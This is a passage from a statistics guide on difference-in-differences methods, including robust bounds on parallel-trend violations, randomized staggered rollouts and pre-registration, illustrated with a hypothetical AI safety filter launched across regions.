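An evaluator can set a limit on how far the groups might have drifted apart after launch and report every effect consistent with it, instead of deciding whether the launch passes. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, made this idea a practical method, with an R package called HonestDiD. They built on Manski and Pepper (2018), who studied how laws on carrying guns affect crime and used the largest violation of parallel trends before a law to limit the violation after it. Manski and Pepper had data on the whole population of interest, so their pre-trends had no sampling error. Rambachan and Roth added several other kinds of limit and confidence intervals that account for sampling error.

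### Relative-magnitude bounds

As in the previous section, let Rₜ = δₜ − δₜ₋₁ be the change in the differential trend from one month to the next. The relative-magnitude restriction limits each change after launch to a multiple M of the largest change before it:

|Rₜ| ≤ M × max |Rₛ|, for every month t ≥ 1

The maximum covers all the monthly changes up to month 0. Setting M to 0 gives parallel trends. Setting M to 1 means that no monthly change after launch can be larger than the largest one before it. The breakdown value is the largest M at which the evaluator can still rule out a zero effect.

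In the filter example, the gap between the groups falls by 1.96 in the month before launch, and the expected estimate is −1.96. The effect in month 1 therefore lies within 1.96M of −1.96. At M = 1 the range runs from −3.92 to 0, so the breakdown value is 1.0. Concluding that the filter works requires assuming that the drift slowed at launch, which did not happen in this example.

The restriction applies to each month, so violations can accumulate, and the bias in the six-month average can reach 3.5 times the monthly limit. The expected average is also 3.5 times the monthly drift, so the breakdown value is again 1.0.

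A low breakdown value can still allow a large bias when the estimate is an average over many months. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) examines how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia, averaged over May to December 2024. The interval excludes zero up to an M of 0.40 with German controls and 0.35 with French ones. A violation that grows by the same amount each month biases the eight-month average by 4.5 times that amount, so an M of 0.40 allows a bias of 1.8 times the largest monthly change before launch.

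### Smoothness bounds and linear extrapolation

A slow drift may be easier to limit by how quickly it can change speed. The smoothness restriction is

|Rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ| ≤ M, for every month t

Here M is an amount in the units of the outcome, such as reports per 10,000 conversations, not a multiple. In the filter example, the drift before launch is −1.96 a month, so the bias in month 1 lies within M of −1.96. Subtracting that bias from the expected estimate leaves an effect between −M and M. This range always includes zero, so no value of M makes the useless filter look effective.

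When M is zero, the drift must continue in a straight line, so the bounds reduce to linear extrapolation. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) recommends reporting a single estimate of this kind when a simple curve fits the pre-launch data well, and bounds when it does not. The World Bank's Development Impact blog calls it a very strong assumption that the drift continues exactly, particularly with few periods before treatment.

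In the filter example, linear extrapolation gives the unbiased but noisy estimate described in the previous section, with a standard error of 1.73. With 12 months of data before launch and the same monthly noise, the standard error would fall to 0.83, but the estimate would then rely on the drift having been linear for the whole year.

An evaluator can also restrict the direction of the violation. Rambachan and Roth suggest this for Ashenfelter's dip, where researchers expect a rebound and can limit its size relative to the dip. In the earlier example of a filter launched after a spike of four reports, the evaluator could assume that between none and all of the spike would have faded without the filter. If the spike was temporary, the expected estimate is −4 and the effect lies between −4 and 0. If it was permanent, the expected estimate is 0 and the effect lies between 0 and 4. Both ranges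 include the true effect of zero, so the evaluator does not have to guess which case applies.

### Allowing for noise in the pre-launch estimates

The breakdown value of 1.0 assumes that the evaluator knows the true drift. Among the launches that pass the ordinary pre-trend test, the average estimates are −2.36 after launch and 1.16 before it, and the ratio of their sizes gives a breakdown value of about 2.0. An evaluator who ignored sampling error would report that the filter's benefit would persist under a violation twice as large as any seen before launch.

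Five out of six passing launches have a ratio above 1, and almost half have a ratio above 2. The noise that helps a launch pass shrinks the ratio's denominator and usually enlarges its numerator.

Rambachan and Roth's intervals take account of the noise on both sides. For a given M, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a candidate effect and subtract it from the post-launch estimate. The remainder is an estimate of the violation after launch.
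2. Use the covariance matrix to check whether any true violations within the bound could plausibly have produced the estimates before and after launch.
3. Keep the candidate if some could, and repeat for other candidates.
4. Carry out these steps separately for each month and direction in which the largest pre-launch violation could have occurred, and keep every candidate that survives at least once.

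With a candidate effect of zero and an M of 1, the two coefficients should add up to zero or more on average if the gap was truly falling before launch. In the typical passing launch they add up to −1.20, with a standard error of 1.73. This is less than one standard error below zero, so zero stays in the interval. Repeating the check for smaller values of M gives a breakdown value of about 0.3 instead of 2.0.

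For smoothness bounds, Rambachan and Roth use a different interval, which extrapolates from a weighted average of the earlier monthly changes and adds a margin for the worst bias the bound allows. Recent months are a better guide to the drift at launch, but including older months reduces the noise, so they choose the weights that give the shortest interval.

| Interval for the typical passing launch (−2.36 and 1.16) | Lower end | Upper end |
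|---|---|---|
| Usual 95% interval | −4.3 | −0.4 |
| Relative magnitudes, M = 1, ignoring noise | −3.5 | −1.2 |
| Relative magnitudes, M = 1, allowing for noise | −5.2 | 1.7 |
| Linear extrapolation | −4.6 | 2.2 |
| Smoothness, M = 0.5, allowing for noise | −4.7 | 2.3 |

Noisier pre-launch data widen these intervals, so a developer gains nothing by running a small evaluation. However, when trends are parallel, these intervals miss real effects more often than the usual interval does. If a filter prevents three reports, the usual interval detects the effect 85% of the time, while the relative-magnitude interval with M set to 1 detects it slightly less than half the time.

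The 95% guarantee holds across all launches, but not necessarily among those that pass a test. If an evaluator of the useless filter showed the relative-magnitude interval only after a pass, the intervals shown would exclude the true effect of zero about 10% of the time. The interval should replace the test, and the evaluator should publish it whether or not the launch would have passed.

### Two published results under the bounds

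An evaluation can continue after a failed pre-trend test. In July 2009 France cut its value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5%, and Benzarti and Carloni compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms. The pre-trend test rejected parallel trends (p < 0.01) because the groups diverged between 2006 and 2007, but the jump after the tax cut was larger than that divergence. When Rambachan and Roth reanalysed the data with M = 1, the interval for the 2009 effect on log profits was 0.07 to 0.31, and the breakdown value was about 2. The interval for the average effect over four years included zero at M = 1.

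Whether 2 is high enough depends on what happened in 2009, when France was also in a deep recession. Rambachan and Roth concede that the gap between the recession's effects on restaurants and on other firms may have been larger than for any earlier shock.

Smoothness bounds changed the other result more. Lovenheim and Willen studied how American laws requiring school districts to bargain with teachers' unions affected the way pupils fared at work as adults. Fifteen years after a law passed, the usual estimate for women's employment was negative and statistically significant. But women's employment had already been falling in those states, and when Rambachan and Roth allowed that trend to continue in a straight line, the estimate became positive. This positive estimate was no longer significant if the slope could change by about 0.01 percentage points between consecutive cohorts. The negative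 estimate for men lost significance at about the same point.

### Rollouts in several waves

In a rollout with several waves, the bounds can fail because different waves contribute to different coefficients. Suppose reports in the first wave fall by two a month relative to regions still waiting, while an equally large second wave does not drift. While both waves contribute, the average differential trend falls by one a month and reaches −3 in month 3. If only the first wave has data for month 4, the differential trend that month is −8. This drop of five is five times the largest pre-launch change, although neither wave's drift has changed. *Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD* (2025) avoids comparing different mixtures of waves by limiting each wave's later violations to a multiple of its own earlier ones.

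Averaging can also hide a serious problem in a few waves. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a housing bubble in some treated cohorts that inflated the estimated effect to 6.7. Relative-magnitude bounds on the pooled data made the effect look robust, even to violations larger than the whole visible pre-trend. Smoothness bounds were too wide to be useful because the bubble was a smooth rise. Without the cohorts that had bubble-like pre-trends, the effect was close to zero. Dropping cohorts because of their pre-trends has the selection problem described earlier, but plotting each wave separately would at least have exposed the bubble.

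### Covariates measured too late

Evaluators often adjust for covariates, such as the number of active users, by comparing groups with similar values. Bounds based on the adjusted pre-trends are then reliable only if the adjustment is. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora, 2026) shows that a covariate measured after the pre-launch period has begun can hide part of the drift.

Arora's clearest case is a study of how automatic telephone exchanges affected the employment of young women as operators in 2,845 American cities. Without adjustment, the two pre-automation coefficients on the logarithm of employment are −0.31 and −0.21, because operator jobs were already growing faster in cities that were about to automate. The published study adjusts for each city's population and number of employed young women in the same census year as the outcome, which shrinks the coefficients to −0.13 and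 −0.06. A growing city gains both residents and operators, so adjusting for its current population removes the growth that the coefficients should show. Adjusting instead for the 1910 values, which predate every comparison, barely changes the unadjusted coefficients.

Adjusting for the 1910 values instead of the census-year ones lowers the breakdown value from 2.15 to 0.70 and shrinks the estimated effect from −0.62 to −0.45. Automation still appears to have reduced operators' employment, but the result is much less robust than it looked.

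Arora found 90 recent articles in leading economics journals that adjust for characteristics that change over time, and 77 of them measure at least one of these characteristics too late. Those 77 are exposed to the problem, but the survey doesn't establish how many are wrong. The researchers could have checked in 71 of them, because the data include an earlier value.

The check is whether the late value of the covariate still predicts pre-treatment changes in the outcome, conditional on the treatment and the early value. If it does, the evaluator can calculate how far it shifts each pre-launch coefficient by removing everything the early covariate and the treatment explain from the earlier outcomes, then running the original adjusted analysis on what is left. Any pre-trend that appears is an artefact of the late measurement. Arora advises switching to the early value if the shift is about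 as large as the standard error of the largest pre-launch coefficient.

Measuring every covariate at an early date can distort the estimate. In a study of Medicaid expansion and deaths among working-age adults, late measurement shifted the coefficients by at most 0.6 deaths per 100,000, against standard errors of about 2. But measuring all the covariates in 2009 instead of 2013 raised the estimated effect from 0.46 to 4.49 deaths. Most of the change came from the unemployment rate, because 2009 was the peak of a recession and did not reflect a county's usual conditions. Evaluators of AI rollouts could have the same problem if they measure a covariate, such as the share of new users, in an early month with an unusual promotion.

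### Parallel before launch, then a shock

Relative-magnitude bounds are narrowest when the two groups' trends are perfectly parallel before launch, even if something unusual happens afterwards. Suppose reports are steady in both groups before launch, then rise by five in the waiting regions and stay flat where the filter is live. The estimated effect is −5. The largest pre-launch violation is zero, so the bounds have no width and the breakdown value is infinite.

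Leavitt (2026) points out in *Beyond Pretrends* that two explanations fit such data equally well. A news event may have put upward pressure on reports in every region, in which case the filter prevented a rise where it was in use. Or something may have affected only the waiting regions, in which case the filter did nothing. More data on the outcome would not help decide between them.

Leavitt therefore bases the bound on discordance, the difference between the comparison group's change after launch and the changes either group made in earlier periods:

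|bias| ≤ M × max |earlier change in either group − comparison group's change after launch|

In this example the largest difference is five, so with M at 1 the effect lies between −10 and 0.

The choice of bound matters in Leavitt's own application, a study of South African politics in the 1970s. After Malawi and Mozambique withdrew much of the foreign labour from the gold mines, the vote share of parties to the right of the ruling National Party rose by 0.22 in districts with mines and by 0.11 elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 0.11. If the mining districts would instead have repeated their own change from 1970 to 1974 without the shock, the effect would be 0.25. Before the shock, the two groups' changes never differed by more than about 0.03, which gives a breakdown value of roughly 3.3 under relative magnitudes, ignoring sampling error. The largest discordance is about 0.15, so the breakdown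 value under Leavitt's bound is only 0.7.

Leavitt stresses that these wider bounds do not mean that parallel trends have become less plausible. A shock common to both groups widens the bounds even if it causes no bias. This is a serious drawback for AI rollouts, where model updates and news events often reach every region at once. If the developer's records show that an update reached both groups on the same day, the evaluator has a reason to prefer the comparison with waiting regions, though the update could still have affected the two groups differently.

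The discordance can also mislead when it compares changes over periods of different lengths. If both groups rise by one report a month, the comparison group rises by six over six months, but each earlier monthly change is only one. The discordance is then five, even though the trends are exactly parallel. Leavitt suggests expressing all changes per unit of time before comparing them.

### Ranking the launch among past changes

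When the history is long, an evaluator can use all the earlier monthly changes instead of only the largest. In *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, de Chaisemartin (2026) proposes ranking the change at launch among them. To test whether the effect is zero, the evaluator ranks the monthly changes in the gap by absolute value and rejects zero if the change at launch is in the top 5%. To test any other effect, the evaluator first subtracts it from the change at launch. The confidence set contains every effect that the test doesn't reject.

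This method assumes that, without the deployment, the absolute monthly changes would have had the same distribution throughout, rather than that trends are parallel. In the filter example, with a long history, the gap falls by 1.96 in a typical month both before and after launch. The change at launch is therefore not unusual, and the evaluator declares the useless filter effective only about 5% of the time. The confidence set extends about 3.6 reports on either side of the estimate. If trends are parallel, it extends about 1.96 reports, and the method detects a filter that prevents three reports as often as the usual interval does.

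The history has to be long because the change at launch can easily be the largest of a few changes by chance. With three earlier changes, this would happen a quarter of the time. Reducing that to one in 20 takes 19 earlier changes, which requires 20 months of data before launch. Weekly data would provide 19 changes sooner, but the comparison would then cover only the effect in the first week.

The pattern of past changes also has to be stable, including its rare large changes, and model updates can disrupt it. Suppose the standard deviation of monthly changes in the gap was 0.5 under a retired model and is 2 under its successor. An evaluator who ranked a launch under the new model against the old model's history would find a "significant" effect about 62% of the time, even if the filter did nothing. Discarding the old history may leave too little data, since a model that has been live for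 four months provides only about 17 weekly changes. The problem is smaller if updates have always arrived every few weeks and affected regions unevenly, because the history then already includes such disruptions.

### A proxy for the cause of the drift

All these methods infer the later drift from past outcomes or from the comparison group. *Pre-event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design* (Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro, 2019) instead uses another variable that reflects the cause of the drift. The method assumes that this unobserved cause affects the variable in much the same way as it affects the outcome, and that the treatment does not affect the variable, according to the summary in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025).

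Suppose reports are falling in the first-wave regions because fewer users there are asking for harmful content. The number of such requests could serve as the proxy. Before launch, the gap in requests falls by four a month and the gap in reports falls by two, so a drop of one request goes with a drop of half a report. After launch, the gap in requests falls by ten and the gap in reports falls by eight. The decline in requests accounts for five of those eight reports, which leaves an effect of −3.

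Linear extrapolation would have subtracted only two reports and put the effect at −6, because it doesn't account for the faster decline after launch. The proxy does, but it fails if the filter itself discourages people from making harmful requests, because part of the filter's benefit would then count as drift. The proxy also needs a clear pre-trend. If requests barely moved before launch, the ratio of reports to requests would be mostly noise.

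### Justifying a bound

An evaluator can make any of these intervals narrow by choosing a small enough M, so the choice needs a reason, preferably written down before the results are in. The evaluator should choose the type of restriction before choosing M. Rambachan and Roth recommend relative magnitudes when the main worry is sudden shocks, such as industry-specific ones, and smoothness when it is a slow change, such as a long-run shift in the workforce.

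They suggest an M of 1 as a natural starting point for relative magnitudes when there are about as many periods before treatment as after. That value is too optimistic when the history before launch is short. If monthly violations are independent and equally variable, and there are three months before launch and six after, the largest violation has a two-in-three chance of falling after launch. An evaluator with long enough logs can use pretend launch dates, like Ibrahim and Zaki's, to calculate how often the following six months contained a larger violation than any in the months before.

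For smoothness bounds, M is easier to interpret when translated into a familiar quantity. In the study of teachers' unions, Rambachan and Roth asked how much school quality would have to change to produce a given violation. Earlier research had found that a one-standard-deviation increase in teacher quality raises adult employment by 0.4 percentage points, so an M of 0.01 percentage points allows the trend's slope to change from one cohort to the next by the equivalent of a fortieth of a standard deviation of teacher quality. A reader who knows about schools can judge whether that is generous. An evaluator of a filter could ask what change in the share of new users would have the same effect on reports.

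Bach and colleagues think most researchers would find it hard to specify bounds on the trend itself. They ask instead how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, measured by how much of the variation in treatment and in outcome changes it would explain. The evaluator can leave out a known covariate, see how much the estimate moves, and judge whether anything unmeasured could plausibly matter more. This approach assumes that controlling for some complete list of confounders would restore parallel trends, an assumption Rambachan and Roth do not make.

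A second comparison group can also provide a bound. Roth and colleagues mention methods for cases where researchers know that one untreated group is more exposed to the confounding events than the treated group and another is less exposed. For instance, if a news event raises reports most in regions with many young users, the evaluator could compare the first wave with waiting regions that have a larger share of young users, and then with waiting regions that have a smaller share. If the event's impact rises steadily with that share, the true effect lies between the two estimates.

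Pre-launch data cannot justify a bound on the effect of something that starts on launch day, such as a simultaneous model update. The bound has to come from elsewhere, for instance from regions that received the update without the filter. If reports in those regions fell by between two and four, an estimate of −5 in the first wave implies that the filter prevented between one and three reports.

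## Designing the rollout so that less depends on the test

The methods described so far take the launch order as given. An organisation that has not launched yet can choose the order at random, and the evaluator then no longer has to argue that the groups would have followed parallel trends.

### Drawing the launch order by lot

In a stepped-wedge design, every group starts without the intervention and then receives it in one of several waves, in random order. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes a typical example, which tested a programme to reduce unnecessary antibiotics when patients leave hospital. Researchers recorded outcomes at ten hospitals for 24 weeks. The hospitals then started the programme one at a time, two weeks apart, in random order.

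Trials of AI systems use the same design. UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, used it to test software that drafts clinical notes from consultations, because launching the software for all clinicians at once was impractical (*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*). The protocol in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* applies the design to Brazilian cities.

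*Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) defines timing as random if, given the number of units that start on each date, every allocation of units to dates is equally likely. Nothing about a region can then influence when it launches, which removes the selection problems described earlier. Averaged over all possible allocations, the first wave and the waiting regions would have the same outcomes in every month without the measure. This condition is stronger than parallel trends, and it holds whether outcomes are measured in levels or logarithms. The evaluator still has to assume no anticipation and no spillovers.

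A random draw may still put the two regions where reports are falling fastest in the first wave. But an error in the other direction is just as likely, and the evaluator can calculate how often chance alone would produce an estimate as large as the actual one.

If the developer followed the draw, any gap between the groups before launch is due to chance, and a correctly sized 5% pre-trend test rejects in 5% of rollouts. A rejection is therefore a reason to check whether anyone departed from the draw.

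Roth and Sant'Anna's main example is a Chicago programme that trained police officers to treat people with respect and neutrality. The police department gave officers random training dates, but officers in a pilot and in special units trained in large batches, outside the random order. Roth and Sant'Anna found a significant imbalance in the use of force before training when they included those officers, but not when they excluded them. They warn that such checks can still have little power.

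Other officers may have volunteered to train early, but the data contain only the actual training dates. A developer should record both the launch date it drew for each region and the date the region actually launched. Comparing regions by their drawn dates prevents launches ahead of schedule from biasing a test of whether the measure has any effect, though it makes a real effect look smaller.

### A more precise estimate

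Random order also allows the evaluator to use the pre-launch data more efficiently. With one launch and one month on each side of it, consider estimates of the form

estimate = (gap after launch) − β × (gap before launch)

Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, and a simple comparison after launch sets it to 0. Under random timing the gap before launch is zero on average, so every value of β gives an unbiased estimate. Roth and Sant'Anna choose the one with the smallest variance:

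β* = Cov(gap after, gap before) / Var(gap before)

Sarfati and Vilfort's residualisation rests on the same principle. Suppose that, by chance, the first-wave regions have four more reports per 10,000 conversations than the others before launch. Difference-in-differences subtracts all four from the post-launch difference. If only half of such a chance gap usually lasts until the next month, it is better to subtract two.

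The gain depends on the correlation ρ between a region's outcomes in the two months. Suppose the variance is the same in both months and the effect is the same everywhere. Then β* equals ρ, and if the simple comparison has variance V, difference-in-differences has variance 2(1 − ρ)V and the efficient estimate has variance (1 − ρ²)V. When ρ is 0.5, both standard methods have variance V and the efficient estimate has 0.75V, the same reduction that a third more data would give. When ρ is 0.99, difference-in-differences is almost as precise as the efficient estimate, while the simple comparison has a standard error about seven times as large.

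In the Chicago data, which cover 5,537 officers over 72 months, the efficient estimator's standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. The efficient estimator ruled out reductions in complaints of more than 13%, while the older method ruled out only those above 33%. In simulations based on the same data, the standard deviation of the efficient estimates was 1.39 to 1.85 times smaller. A standard deviation 1.85 times smaller is equivalent to having about 3.4 times as much data.

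A rollout across a few regions may gain much less, because β is harder to estimate with so few units. Roth and Sant'Anna found that confidence intervals can be unreliable when the evaluator adjusts for many pre-launch differences. They recommend keeping the number of differences adjusted for small relative to the square root of the number of units. With six regions, the evaluator could adjust for one at most.

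The efficient estimator also fails if the order was not random. If the first-wave regions always have ten more reports than the others, a β of 0.5 leaves a bias of five reports, whereas difference-in-differences has none. An evaluator who doubts that the developer followed the draw should therefore not use the efficient estimator.

### How many regions to launch in each wave

Xiong, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, calculate which schedule gives the most precise estimate. If regions differed permanently but nothing changed over time, it would be best to launch everywhere halfway through. If months differed but regions did not, it would be best to have the measure live in half the regions throughout. When both differ, and the measure has its full effect immediately, the best share of regions live in month t of T is

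(2t − 1) / 2T

This share rises by the same amount every month. If the effect takes several months to develop, the best schedule is S-shaped, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. For example, over 12 months, with effects that last two months beyond the first, the share is 0% in month 1, 5% in month 2 and 15% in month 3. It then rises by ten percentage points a month until month 10, and reaches 100% in month 12. The same pattern should apply within each group of similar regions.

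The table applies the precision formula for immediate effects to six regions over four months.

| Regions live in months 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Precision, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 98% |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 89% |
| 0, 2, 4, 4 | 89% |
| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 80% |
| 0, 6, 6, 6 | 0% |

The most precise schedule in the table has one region live from the start, so there is no baseline month when all six regions are without the measure. Launching in two regions a month keeps a baseline month and is only slightly less precise. The estimate is equally precise whether the last two regions launch in month 3 or keep waiting. A simultaneous launch provides no information about the measure's effect because it leaves no region for comparison.

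### Randomisation inference with few regions

Austin and colleagues used randomisation inference on state laws whose timing nobody had drawn by lot. In a stepped-wedge design it has a firmer basis, because the developer really did pick one order at random from a known list. The evaluator takes four steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the difference-in-differences estimate, before seeing the data.
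2. List every order that the draw could have produced.
3. Suppose that the measure has no effect on any region. The outcomes would then have been the same under every order, so recalculate the statistic for each one from the recorded data.
4. Find the share of orders, including the actual one, whose statistic is at least as extreme as the actual one. This share is the p-value.

Suppose regions A and B receive a filter in month 1, and C and D receive it in month 2. Between months 0 and 1, reports change by −4 in A, −3 in B, 0 in C and +1 in D. The first wave could have been any of six pairs of regions.

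| First wave | Estimated effect in month 1 |
|---|---|
| A and B (actual) | −4 |
| A and C | −1 |
| A and D | 0 |
| B and C | 0 |
| B and D | +1 |
| C and D | +4 |

The actual estimate is the lowest of the six, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 0.33, because it also counts the +4 estimate. With only six estimates, no effect, however large, could be significant at the 5% level in this design.

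Six regions can launch in three waves of two in 90 different orders, because there are 15 possible first waves and six possible second waves for each. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/90, or about 0.011. A statistic that only compares the first wave with the other four regions in month 1 has at most 15 different values, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/15, or about 0.067. Adding the comparison between the second and third waves in month 2 allows the p-value to reach 1/90. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Guided Intervention (MINDxYOU) for Reducing Stress* reports a trial this small, which assigned six clusters of Spanish health workers to three start dates.

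More launch dates help because they allow more possible launch orders. Ten hospitals that start one at a time have over 3.6 million possible orders, and an evaluator can test a random sample of them. If the developer wants to rule out some orders, such as those that put its two largest regions first, it should set the rule before drawing the order, and the evaluator should exclude the same orders from the test.

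The p-value is exact only for the hypothesis that the measure affects nobody. The average effect could also be zero because benefits in some regions cancel out harms in others. Roth and Sant'Anna show that if the statistic is the efficient estimate divided by its standard error, then in large samples the test is also valid for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero. They recommend reporting this p-value next to the usual interval.

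### When results change the schedule

Few companies will commit to a fixed schedule for a system that might fail. *SQR* (2018) reports that an average experiment at LinkedIn took four steps of about six days each to reach all users, and that engineers and product managers usually decided each step. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that tests the metrics every hour and withdraws the feature if any of them gets significantly worse.

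A developer can adjust a rollout schedule in response to results and still make a valid comparison, provided that the results determine only how many users come next and those users are chosen at random. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) propose such a rule in *Balancing Risk and Reward*. The developer sets a limit on the total harm that a release may cause and a tolerance for the risk of exceeding that limit. Before each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to find the largest group, up to half the users, that keeps this risk within the tolerance. If an overall tolerance of 5% is spread evenly over four stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 1.3%. Each stage has its own randomly assigned treatment and control groups.

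The evaluator must then compare the groups within each stage. Suppose a useless filter covers 10% of users in week 1 and 50% in week 2, and a news event in week 2 raises reports from 30 to 40 per 10,000 conversations for everyone. Most of the filter's data come from week 2, so pooling both weeks gives an average of 38.3 with the filter and 33.6 without it. The filter appears to add almost five reports per 10,000 conversations, even though the difference within each week is zero. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a real marketing test where this happened. An algorithm kept shifting traffic between two messages whose performance varied over time, and the message with the better overall average did worse in the daily comparisons.

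Comparing within stages does not remove the bias, described earlier, in the estimate used to approve the next stage. But if that stage draws new users, their results provide a fresh estimate because they played no part in the decision.

It is safer to stop an experiment once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its sign. Xiong and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this. It divides the units into three sets and uses data from the first to determine how fast to extend the treatment in the other two, data from the second to determine when to stop, and data from the third to measure the noise for the final confidence interval. The effect estimate uses all three sets. Stopping does not bias the estimate as long as the noise is symmetric around zero, because the algorithm then responds only to the size of the errors, not their direction. In simulated experiments on real data, their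 designs could cut the cost of experimenting by more than half.

Changing the measure being rolled out in response to results is more serious than changing the pace of the rollout. If the developer tightens a filter wherever reports stay high, the old setting affects the reports, which then affect the new setting. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) calls this treatment-confounder feedback and notes that staggered launches alone do not create it. A developer can avoid it by keeping the filter's settings fixed until the comparison ends.

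### Spillovers between users

Randomizing individual users gives many more units than randomizing regions, but users affect one another. Suppose a filter prevents three reports per 10,000 conversations among the users who have it, but some of them turn to friends who don't. Reports among unfiltered users then rise by 0.5 per 10,000 conversations for every ten percentage points of coverage. The gap between the two groups is 3.5 reports at 10% coverage and 5.5 at 50%, although a full launch would prevent only three.

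The usual remedy for spillovers is to use larger units. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a driver feature city by city, because drivers in the same city compete for passengers. Using larger units leaves fewer of them, so the developer has to weigh spillovers against the limits on small designs described above.

The rollout can also help measure the spillovers, since coverage changes from stage to stage. In the filter example, a gap that grows with coverage suggests spillovers. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, fit several models of how users affect each other and select the one that best predicts the stages left out of the fitting. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) shows that combining stages with different coverage reduces the bias from spillovers, but much of it can remain if coverage never gets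 very high. Its analysis also assumes that one stage does not affect the next and that the treatment effect is constant over time. If a news event made the filter more useful halfway through the rollout, the change could be mistaken for a spillover.

### Delaying a safety measure

Researchers often defend stepped-wedge trials on the grounds that everyone eventually receives the intervention. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* found this argument, combined with a belief that the intervention works, in 13 of 31 articles from 2010 to 2014. The review rejects the argument because, if withholding an effective treatment is wrong, delaying it also needs a justification. Some people also leave before their group's turn comes, and a filter that arrives in June can't undo harm it would have prevented in March.

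Limited capacity is a better justification. If a developer can support only two new regions a month, some regions have to wait under any schedule, and choosing the order by lottery adds no overall delay. Real uncertainty about whether a measure does more good than harm is another justification, since a filter may also block legitimate requests for help. A developer that is confident a measure works and could launch it everywhere immediately should do so and accept a weaker evaluation.

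When some regions clearly need the measure more, the developer can launch there first and randomize the order within each risk tier. Suppose three high-risk regions launch one at a time, followed by three low-risk regions. The evaluator compares each region only with those still waiting in its own tier, and reshuffles launch dates only within tiers. This leaves 3! × 3! = 36 possible orders instead of 720. The smallest possible p-value therefore rises from 0.001 to 0.028, which is a modest drawback given that the high-risk regions are protected first.

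The comparison ends when the last wave launches. A four-step ramp like LinkedIn's takes less than a month, which is too short to detect an effect that takes three months to appear. A lasting holdout, a small random group that continues without the measure, allows the comparison to continue. With a million users, a 5% holdout gives a standard error about 2.3 times as large as an even split would, which is often acceptable for common outcomes but not for rare incidents. When the measure protects people, a holdout is harder to defend than a delay. The developer can limit the holdout to low-risk users and set an end date, but the long-term estimate then applies only to those users.

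### Model updates and monitoring

When the rollout order is random, a model update that reaches every region on the same day does not favour either group on average, but it can change how well the filter works. If the update arrives in month 3, the estimates for the first two months describe the filter's effect on the old model, and later estimates describe its effect on the new one. An evaluator could mistake the difference for an effect that grows or fades with time.

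The simplest protection is to keep the same model version in all regions until the comparison ends. If a fix cannot wait, the developer should release it everywhere at once, and the evaluator should report results for each version separately. *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a study of cancer-care staff in Romania, records tool versions. One AI tool stayed at version 2.4 throughout, while another moved from 5.1 to 5.2 in September 2025 without changing the types of event it logged.

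An update or a new detection tool that arrives together with the filter can bias the estimate even if the rollout order is drawn by lot. The developer should therefore install monitoring in every region well before the first wave, as the antibiotic trial did with its 24-week baseline. The developer can also use this early data to measure how strongly outcomes persist from month to month, which the efficient estimator requires.

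### What to register in advance

The evaluator should publish the plan, with a date stamp, before anyone sees the outcomes. The table gives entries for a filter that launches in six regions, two each month. The power figure assumes separate tests and, as before, standard errors of 1 and correlations of 0.5.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Harmful-response reports per 10,000 conversations, in levels, with one version of the detection tool |
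| Window | From six months before the first launch until the day before the third wave launches |
| Comparison group | Regions still waiting, according to the dates in the draw |
| Violation of concern | Managers ignore the draw and move regions with falling reports forward |
| Power | 50% against a drift of 0.31 reports a month, which would bias the first-month estimate by the same amount |
| If the test fails | Publish the planned estimate anyway, explain every departure from the draw, and add relative-magnitude bounds with M = 1 |

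The last entry matters most, because it removes the decision that causes pre-testing bias. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, describe the ideal as a complete contingent plan, which specifies an analysis for every possible result. Few researchers manage to write one. One study of sleep among the urban poor had a 31-page plan that still left part of the analysis open, because the right method depended on how participants responded.

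Evaluators can depart from the plan if they say why. A departure for reasons unrelated to the data, such as a better estimator becoming available, needs no statistical correction. If the data prompted the departure, evaluators can use Sarfati and Vilfort's method, which calculates the estimate and interval conditional on the results that would have led to the same departure. Suppose an evaluator adds an unplanned result for one region only because it is significant at the 5% level. The correction shrinks an estimate 2.1 standard errors from zero to about 0.2 standard errors, but barely changes an estimate four standard errors from zero.

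## How published evaluations of AI rollouts have used pre-trend tests

Outside evaluators usually can't choose the launch dates they study. In four recent evaluations, office managers, individual programmers, banks and OpenAI set the dates. All four studies plot the gap between the groups before the launch, but the plots support some of the studies' conclusions much better than others.

### An assistant that managers handed out

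*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies an AI assistant that suggests replies to customer-support agents while they chat with customers. A large software company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines.

Agents could use the assistant only after a three-hour training session. Two people ran all the sessions alongside their other work, and the company's budget capped the number of users. Managers in each office decided which agents were trained and when. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. In the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

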